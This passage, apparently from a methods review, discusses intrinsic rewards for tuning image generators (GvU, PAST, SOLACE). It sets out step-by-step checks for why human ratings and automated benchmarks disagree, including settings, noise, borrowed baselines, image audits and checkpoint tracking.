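Some generators can also read images, which allows a more direct version of the same idea. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, tuned X-Omni, a single model that both describes and draws images. Their reward, GvU, is the probability that the model's reading side gives to the prompt as a description of the image:

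$$R = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p(T_j \mid \text{image},\, T_1, \dots, T_{j-1})\right)^{1/L}$$

where $T_1, \dots, T_L$ are the prompt's tokens. The root keeps long prompts from scoring lower just because they are long.

GvU measures how strongly the image points to the prompt, which is close to what CANDOR tries to estimate indirectly. X-Omni's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. On GenEval++, which has harder prompts and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, it rose from 0.282 to 0.404. A weaker version of X-Omni, which was much worse at generating images but slightly better at interpreting them, improved by a larger percentage. This fits the explanation that the model's ability to interpret images was improving its ability to generate them.

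Pan and colleagues report two results in support of the reward, but neither tests the comparison used in training. The better version of X-Omni had a higher average reward than the weaker one (0.045 against 0.018), but this compares generators, much as Kim and Cho compared sampling settings. The reward for the same images also fell when they removed the words for counts, colours or positions from the prompts. This test changes the prompt, whereas GRPO compares different images made from the same prompt.

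GvU might have its own bias towards simplicity. "Two birds" is a less likely description of two birds in front of a busy harbour than of two birds on a white background. A generator could therefore raise this reward by leaving out everything the prompt didn't mention, and GenEval wouldn't penalize the omissions. A within-group test like the one in CANDOR, with file size included, would show whether this happens.

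*PAST*, by Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), uses an intrinsic reward equal to the squared distance between a partly finished image and the noise it started from. This supplements an external reward that arrives only once the image is complete. The intrinsic reward encourages the generator to move away from the noise quickly, and its weight shrinks as the image becomes cleaner. Its formula contains neither the prompt nor any measure of quality, so only the external reward evaluates the result. Yan and colleagues report improvements of up to 29.5% in preference optimization, but their method also stops generation early on easy prompts and adjusts the KL penalty as it goes, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the intrinsic reward.

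Few studies have tested intrinsic rewards with human raters. Chen and colleagues used no human subjects, so their claim that people prefer the less certain generator's images rests on automated scores. The main evaluation of GvU is also automated. Kim and Cho did run a user study, and its 40 participants preferred SOLACE's images to the untuned generator's.

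## Finding the cause when raters and benchmarks disagree

The 40 people in Kim and Cho's study preferred SOLACE's images. However, when Lee and colleagues later ran the usual automated benchmarks on the public SOLACE checkpoint (the saved copy of the tuned generator), most scores were flat or slightly lower than before tuning.

A disagreement like this has many possible causes, and it saves work to start with those that are cheapest to check:

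1. Check that the raters and the benchmarks judged the same checkpoint, prompts, resolution and settings.
2. Compare the gap with the noise on each side.
3. Set aside any score used in training.
4. Separate image quality from prompt fidelity.
5. Have people audit the images on which the verdicts differ.
6. Plot the reward, held-out metrics and human preference over several checkpoints.

The first thing to check is the settings, because a mismatch there can produce almost any pattern of disagreement. Someone could audit hundreds of images without noticing that one model had run with weaker guidance.

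### The results to explain

SOLACE tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to recover noise from its own images more accurately. For the user study, Kim and Cho collected about 3,600 responses on images for two sets of prompts, PartiPrompts and the HPSv2 prompts. Raters saw one image from each model and answered "left", "right" or "same" to two questions: which image was more realistic and appealing, and which matched the text better. The tuned model won on both. An earlier version of the paper, with about 1,800 responses from 20 people, gives these percentages:

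| Question and prompts | Tuned model | Same | Untuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism and appeal, PartiPrompts | 59.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| Realism and appeal, HPSv2 prompts | 50.6% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| Match with the text, PartiPrompts | 57.3% | 28.4% | 14.3% |
| Match with the text, HPSv2 prompts | 40.6% | 40.6% | 18.8% |

The benchmark results depend on who ran them:

| Score | Kim and Cho: untuned | Tuned | Lee and colleagues: untuned | Tuned |
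| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.687 | 0.692 |
| Written words | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.284 | 0.285 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.39 | 5.38 | 5.35 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.41 | 22.37 | 22.36 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.276 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.08 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.09 |

In Kim and Cho's table, seven of the eight scores rise and HPSv2.1 falls by 0.001. In the re-measurement, GenEval and CLIPScore rise slightly, the score for written words doesn't change, and the other five fall. So besides the disagreement between raters and benchmarks, the two sets of benchmark results differ from each other, even though both should come from the same two models.

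### Step 1: Did everyone judge the same thing?

The human ratings and the automated scores were based on different prompts. Raters saw images for PartiPrompts and the HPSv2 prompts, while the automated scores came from GenEval, DrawBench, and a set of prompts for written words. Tuning could help on one kind of prompt and not on another, in which case both results would be correct. The simplest remedy is to compute the automated scores on the images the raters saw.

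Results can also depend on image resolution. Kim and Cho trained and tested their model at 512 × 512 pixels, then also tested the tuned model at 1024 × 1024. At the higher resolution, GenEval scores and text rendering still improved, but the scores from all four preference models fell. HPSv2.1 dropped from 0.305 to 0.283 and ImageReward from 1.15 to 1.00. Anyone who plans to use the model at the higher resolution should test it at that resolution.

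In that comparison of resolutions, the tuned model's HPSv2.1 score at 512 × 512 is 0.284, but in the main results it is 0.278. The untuned model scored 0.279, so tuning appears to raise the score in one table and lower it in the other. Each of the three models compared also has the same GenEval score at both resolutions, to two decimals, which would be a surprising coincidence if Kim and Cho ran the benchmark separately at each resolution.

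The guidance scale Kim and Cho used is also uncertain. Their main text gives 7.0 for test images, but the supplement gives 4.5 for both training and evaluation. Lee and colleagues tested the untuned model at both scales. Its score for written words was 0.577 at 4.5 and 0.626 at 7.0, a difference nearly as large as the 0.06 gain that Kim and Cho attribute to SOLACE. Its GenEval score rose less, from 0.671 to 0.687. If Kim and Cho used the same scale for both models, the scale alone can't explain the gain. Comparing the untuned model at 4.5 with the tuned one at 7.0 would produce a gain even if tuning had no effect, but there's no evidence that they did this.

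Two papers can also use one benchmark's name for different formulas. Kim and Cho write that they follow GenEval's official procedure, but they describe a counting score with partial credit:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

An image with three boats instead of the four requested gets 0.75 under this formula and 0 under GenEval's official rule. Liu and colleagues use the same formula to compute a training reward, so Kim and Cho may have copied the description without scoring their test images this way. Partial credit should raise scores, so it wouldn't explain why Kim and Cho's untuned model scored lower than Lee and colleagues'.

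Finally, the public checkpoint may not be the model the study evaluated. Kim and Cho evaluate a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights, and a public release could contain either. They could quickly confirm which file produced the study's images.

### One model, several baselines

Different papers report different scores for the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table also includes the figures from *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which introduced the tuning method of that name.

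| Source of the score | GenEval | Written words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DiffusionNFT*, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| *DiffusionNFT*, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Kim and Cho | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Lee and colleagues, guidance scale 4.5 | 0.671 | 0.577 |
| Lee and colleagues, guidance scale 7.0 | 0.687 | 0.626 |

Even with guidance on, the untuned model's GenEval scores range from 0.63 to 0.687, a spread about as large as SOLACE's reported gain. If a researcher measured the public SOLACE checkpoint at 0.692 and took the untuned score of 0.63 from an older paper, the gain would appear to be about 0.06, the same as Kim and Cho report. Lee and colleagues found a gain of only 0.005 when they measured both models themselves.

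Papers often borrow baseline scores from other papers. *V-GRPO* (2026), which proposes another tuning method, credits its baseline results to *DiffusionNFT*. Kim and Cho also took their scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger model in the same family, from *DiffusionNFT*. They conclude that SOLACE brings the Medium model close to the Large one on GenEval, where both score 0.71. But the Large model's score came from 1024 × 1024 images, and the tuned Medium model's came from 512 × 512 images. When Kim and Cho ran the Large model themselves, it scored only 0.51. Lee and colleagues got 0.70 with the Large model's recommended settings, so the 0.51 probably reflects the settings more than the model.

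Copying scores from another paper can also introduce mistakes. For FLUX.1-dev, Kim and Cho list *DiffusionNFT* with a PickScore of 22.69 and an HPSv2.1 of 0.292, but the original table has 22.84 and 0.274. The original scores appear instead in the row for Kim and Cho's own reproduction, so Kim and Cho may have swapped the two rows. If so, SOLACE's apparent HPSv2.1 gain on FLUX.1-dev, from 0.274 to 0.292, disappears.

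The most striking case is a model that Liu and colleagues had already tuned with PickScore as the reward. Kim and Cho trained it further with SOLACE, and Lee and colleagues tested the public checkpoints from before and after. The GenEval scores lead to opposite conclusions:

| Measured by | Before SOLACE | After SOLACE | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Cho | 0.54 | 0.77 | +0.23 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.03 |

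The two changes differ by 0.26, of which 0.21 comes from the starting scores and only 0.05 from the final scores. If Kim and Cho had started from Lee and colleagues' score, their final score of 0.77 would have been a gain of just 0.02.

The 0.54 probably comes from *DiffusionNFT*. Liu and colleagues give no GenEval score for their PickScore-tuned model, but *DiffusionNFT* gives that model a score of 0.54 and marks the row as a test of the official checkpoint. Kim and Cho don't name a source for their row, but it matches the *DiffusionNFT* row exactly on five of the eight scores and closely on the other three. They may have copied part of the row and measured the rest, or run nearly the same evaluation.

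That still doesn't explain why the score was so low. *DiffusionNFT* and Lee and colleagues report nearly the same DrawBench results for this model, with aesthetic scores of 5.90 and 5.91 and PickScores of 23.50 and 23.47. They therefore probably tested the same checkpoint, and a large difference in guidance would most likely have affected these scores too. A general fault in the GenEval scorer also seems unlikely, because the two sources report similar GenEval scores (0.95 and 0.94) for the model that Liu and colleagues tuned for GenEval. Something may have gone wrong in the GenEval run that produced the low score. To find out, someone would have to repeat that run with saved images and published settings.

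The choice of baseline changes what SOLACE appears to have done. Kim and Cho found that PickScore fell while GenEval rose, and concluded that SOLACE relieves reward hacking. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, GenEval also fell, as did the score for written words (from 0.73 to 0.68). Both fell about halfway back to the untuned model's scores, and PickScore lost 70% of its gain from the earlier tuning. On these numbers, SOLACE mostly undid the earlier tuning.

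### Step 2: Is the gap larger than the noise?

GenEval has 553 prompts, and Lee and colleagues made four images for each, or 2,212 in total. *DiffusionRVGE* (2026), on another tuning method, uses the same numbers. If about two thirds of the images pass, the standard error of a score is between

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{2212}} \approx 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{553}} \approx 0.02$$

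The lower figure assumes that the four images for a prompt pass or fail independently. The higher one assumes that they always pass or fail together, so that each prompt provides only one piece of information. (The official score averages six task scores instead of all the images, but this makes little difference.)

The 0.02 includes the luck of which prompts the benchmark contains. When two models face the same 553 prompts, most of that luck cancels, and the standard error from the images alone is at most about 0.01 per score. If both models also start from the same noise, their images tend to succeed and fail together, which makes the difference more precise:

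$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on matching images. If each score has a standard error of 0.01, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.014 when $r$ is 0 and 0.006 when $r$ is 0.8.

Lee and colleagues used the same starting noise for both models, but even with $r$ at 0.8, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.012, more than twice their gain of 0.005. Kim and Cho's gain of 0.06 is about four standard errors even without shared noise, so chance differences between images can't easily explain it.

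Chance can't easily explain the conflict between the two papers either. The gains differ by about 0.055, and the standard error of that difference is at most 0.02. The untuned scores, 0.65 and 0.687, also differ by more than would usually happen by chance, which again suggests that the papers used different settings, scoring or checkpoints.

For HPSv2.1, the noise is harder to calculate because the papers don't give the spread between images. Kim and Cho's two figures for the tuned model, 0.278 and 0.284, differ by almost as much as the 0.007 fall Lee and colleagues found. That fall could still be real, since shared noise makes small differences easier to detect, but we would need the differences for each prompt to support it. The number of images also matters. *DiffusionRVGE* uses five images for each of DrawBench's 200 prompts in its main comparison, but only one in its training curves.

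The main unknown in the human ratings is how many different pairs the raters saw. The earlier version of the study had 1,800 responses over two questions and two prompt sets, or about 450 for each combination if they were evenly divided. The least informative design would have all 20 people judge the same 22 or 23 pairs. With the correlations assumed earlier (0.05 for raters and 0.20 for prompts), 450 responses would then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones. The table gives the tuned model's lead in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error for that design.

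| Question and prompts | Lead | Margin, prompt correlation 0.20 | Margin, prompt correlation 0.49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism and appeal, PartiPrompts | 32.5 | 19 | 27 |
| Realism and appeal, HPSv2 prompts | 25.6 | 19 | 26 |
| Match with the text, PartiPrompts | 43.0 | 16 | 23 |
| Match with the text, HPSv2 prompts | 21.8 | 17 | 23 |

All four leads are significant with the lower correlation, but only those on PartiPrompts are significant with the higher one. With either correlation, chance is a poor explanation for the preference on PartiPrompts, unless someone chose the pairs because they favoured the tuned model. Adding 20 more people who judged the same pairs would raise the effective sample size from 77 to only about 91. If every response in the larger study had been about a different prompt, the effective sample size would be over 400.

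### Step 3: Which scores did training use?

SOLACE's reward is self-confidence, which isn't among the eight scores, so all eight can still be used to evaluate it. PickScore was the original reward for the PickScore-tuned model, so a high PickScore is weak evidence that the PickScore tuning helped. Scores from other preference models also need some caution because they may overlap with PickScore, as Liu and colleagues suspect their own quality scores do.

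A score can also influence tuning without being the reward. Kim and Cho compare the final version of SOLACE with ten alternatives that use different numbers of noise samples, group sizes, training prompts and other settings. They make this comparison on the same benchmarks used for the main results. The final version ties with one alternative for the highest score on written words. If all eleven versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.012, the best would score about 0.02 above the average by luck alone. That could account for part of the 0.06 gain. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

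The training prompts also matter. Kim and Cho trained SOLACE on prompts that ask for written words, and the benchmark for written words uses new prompts of the same kind. SOLACE scored 0.67 on that benchmark, but only 0.62 when they trained it on GenEval or PickScore prompts instead. Its GenEval score hardly changed with the training prompts (0.70 or 0.71). The gain in written words is therefore less likely to carry over to ordinary prompts.

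### Step 4: Quality or fidelity?

Raters in the study judged image quality and prompt fidelity separately, so each judgment can be compared with the scores that measure the same thing. Excluding ties, raters preferred the tuned model in 67% to 69% of comparisons on realism and appeal, and in 68% to 80% of comparisons on prompt fidelity.

Kim and Cho's own benchmark figures mostly agree with the raters. The scores for GenEval, written words and CLIPScore all rose, in line with the raters' view of fidelity. The evidence on quality is weaker, because the aesthetic score rose by only 0.03. But that score differs little between generators that work properly, so people could easily notice an improvement that it doesn't reflect.

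In Lee and colleagues' figures, fidelity is harder to explain. Scores for GenEval and written words barely changed, yet raters in the earlier version of the study chose the tuned model four times as often as the untuned one when judging which image better matched a PartiPrompts prompt. GenEval tests only objects, counts, colours and positions, so raters may have noticed something it doesn't test, such as an action or a style. Or they may have rated the nicer-looking image higher on fidelity too, since the same people judged both appearance and fidelity for each pair. Giving each question to a separate group of raters would prevent this.

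### Step 5: Auditing the images

An audit shows which side was wrong about particular images. It needs pairs that have both a human verdict and an automated one, so the benchmark has to score the same images that the raters saw. The auditors can then work as follows:

1. Sort the pairs by verdict, setting aside ties: both sides prefer the tuned model, both prefer the untuned one, only the raters prefer the tuned one, or only the automated score does.
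2. Draw about 50 pairs at random from each group.
3. Show them to at least two new people who know neither the verdicts nor which model made which image. Let them zoom in, and give them a checklist of everything that the prompt asks for.
4. For each pair, have them record the errors in both images before they say which image is better.
5. Compare their notes with the original verdicts, and decide whether the scorer misread an image, the raters missed an error, or the two sides judged different properties.

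The audit also needs the pairs on which raters and the benchmark agree. Without them, it would be as one-sided as the GPT-5.5 check of GenEval's failures.

If the groups differ in size, the auditors also need to weight their counts. Suppose that in 400 pairs, only the raters prefer the tuned model in 120, and only the automated score prefers it in 30. The auditors check 50 of the 120 pairs and find 10 scorer errors, which gives an estimate of 24 for the whole group. They check all 30 pairs in the smaller group and find 15 errors. The larger group contains more errors in total, even though errors are rarer in it.

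For SOLACE, the auditors should look at the backgrounds. Self-confidence is higher for simple images, and a plain, tidy background may look more realistic at a glance than a detailed one with small flaws. Raters might then prefer the tuned model because it leaves things out. Comparing the file sizes of the two models' images would be a quick first test. If the tuned model's files are no smaller, this explanation is much less likely.

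Example images in papers help readers understand a mistake but don't show how common it is, so they can't replace an audit. In one of Kim and Cho's examples, the prompt asks for a yellow bicycle and a red motorcycle. The PickScore-tuned model makes the motorcycle yellow, and the version trained further with SOLACE gets it right. Lee and colleagues say they hand-picked their examples to show differences.

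### Step 6: Following the training

A study of one checkpoint can't show whether people's preference was still growing or had already peaked. Lee and colleagues give scores for three stages of a single CANDOR run, which rewards images that the prompt makes easier to predict:

| Training iteration | GenEval | Written words | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,040 | 0.715 | 0.701 | 0.288 | 0.294 | 22.54 |
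| 1,520 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.286 | 0.295 | 22.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.285 | 0.297 | 22.56 |

The best stage depends on the score used to choose it. GenEval is highest at the first stage and HPSv2.1 at the last. The changes in GenEval and written words are small enough to be mostly noise, so reporting only the best stage would exaggerate the gain.

Three or four checkpoints are usually enough for measuring human preference. Raters should compare each one with the untuned model, using the same prompts and starting noise, so that the results share a baseline. If the reward, held-out metrics and human preference all rise together, the tuning is probably working. If the reward keeps rising after human preference has peaked, the generator has probably started to exploit the reward's errors. The votes in *GDRO* fit this pattern.

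If the reward and people's preferences never move together during training, the reward may have little to do with what people like. Kim and Cho plot SOLACE's self-confidence reward during training, which helps to spot a collapse into blank images, but their user study compares only one tuned version with the original. Adding checkpoints from about one third and two thirds of the way through training would show whether people's preference for SOLACE grows with self-confidence.

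### What remains open, and a test that would help

The description of the user study omits details that affect how far its results can be trusted. Kim and Cho don't say how many prompts they used, how they chose them, or how they recruited the 40 people. They give no confidence intervals or measure of agreement, and they don't say whether they randomised which side each model's image appeared on or used the same starting noise for both models.

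At least five explanations fit the published results:

- The tuned model in the study was better than the public checkpoint.
- SOLACE helps on PartiPrompts and HPSv2 prompts but not on the benchmarks' prompts.
- People noticed an improvement that the automated scores miss.
- Raters liked simpler images, whether or not those images showed everything in the prompt.
- The choice of prompts, pairs or raters favoured the tuned model.

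One new study could separate most of these possible causes by comparing the public checkpoint with the untuned model. Both models would generate images at 512 × 512 pixels, with 40 sampling steps, a guidance scale of 7.0 and the same starting noise. The researchers would use a fixed random rule to draw 100 prompts each from PartiPrompts, the HPSv2 prompts, GenEval and DrawBench. A different group of 60 people would answer each of the two questions. Each person would judge 20 pairs, with the left and right positions randomised, so that every pair gets three judgments per question. The researchers would also run the automated scores on all 800 images and record their file sizes.

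With the lower correlations assumed earlier, the 1,200 judgments on each question would be equivalent to about 510 independent ones. If raters called 30% of the pairs ties, this would be enough to detect a 58:42 preference overall and roughly 62:38 within each set of prompts. The leads in the earlier study were larger than these, so a repeat should detect them if they're real and the public checkpoint has the same strengths.

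If people prefer the tuned model on PartiPrompts and HPSv2 prompts but not on the other two sets, the prompts explain much of the disagreement. If they prefer it on all four sets while the automated scores stay flat, the scores don't capture something people prefer, and the audit and file sizes can show whether the images are better or just simpler. If people have no preference on any set, either the original study was biased towards the tuned model or the public checkpoint isn't the model it tested. Scoring the original study's images could distinguish between those two possibilities without new raters.

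The same checks apply to other disagreements, though the best place to start depends on the pattern.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely causes | Check to run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People prefer the tuned model, but benchmarks are flat | Different prompts; an improvement that the scores miss; a taste for simpler or more striking images | Run the scores on the raters' images, then audit the pairs with different verdicts |
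| The reward rises, but people prefer the untuned model | Reward hacking; lower quality in exchange for better fidelity | Ask about quality and fidelity separately at several checkpoints |
| Benchmarks improve, but people see no difference | Too few prompts or raters; a gain on tasks that the study's prompts rarely include; images that suit the scorer | Calculate the smallest preference the study could detect, then test people on the benchmark's prompts |
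| Held-out preference models rise, but people disagree | The held-out models have the same bias as the reward | Add a different kind of score, and look for a common style such as oversaturation |
| Two papers report opposite effects of the same tuning | Different baselines, guidance, resolution, scoring rules or checkpoints | Run both models in one set-up with shared starting noise, and publish the images |
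| People rate a generator highly, but an old benchmark ranks it low | Benchmark drift | Have people label a random sample of both passes and failures |
| Single images look fine, but users find them repetitive | Loss of variety | Compare sets of images made from the same prompt with different starting noise |
| The winner changes with the treatment of ties or the choice of prompts | The models are nearly equal, or each is better at different things | Report wins, losses and ties for each type of prompt, and add new prompts |
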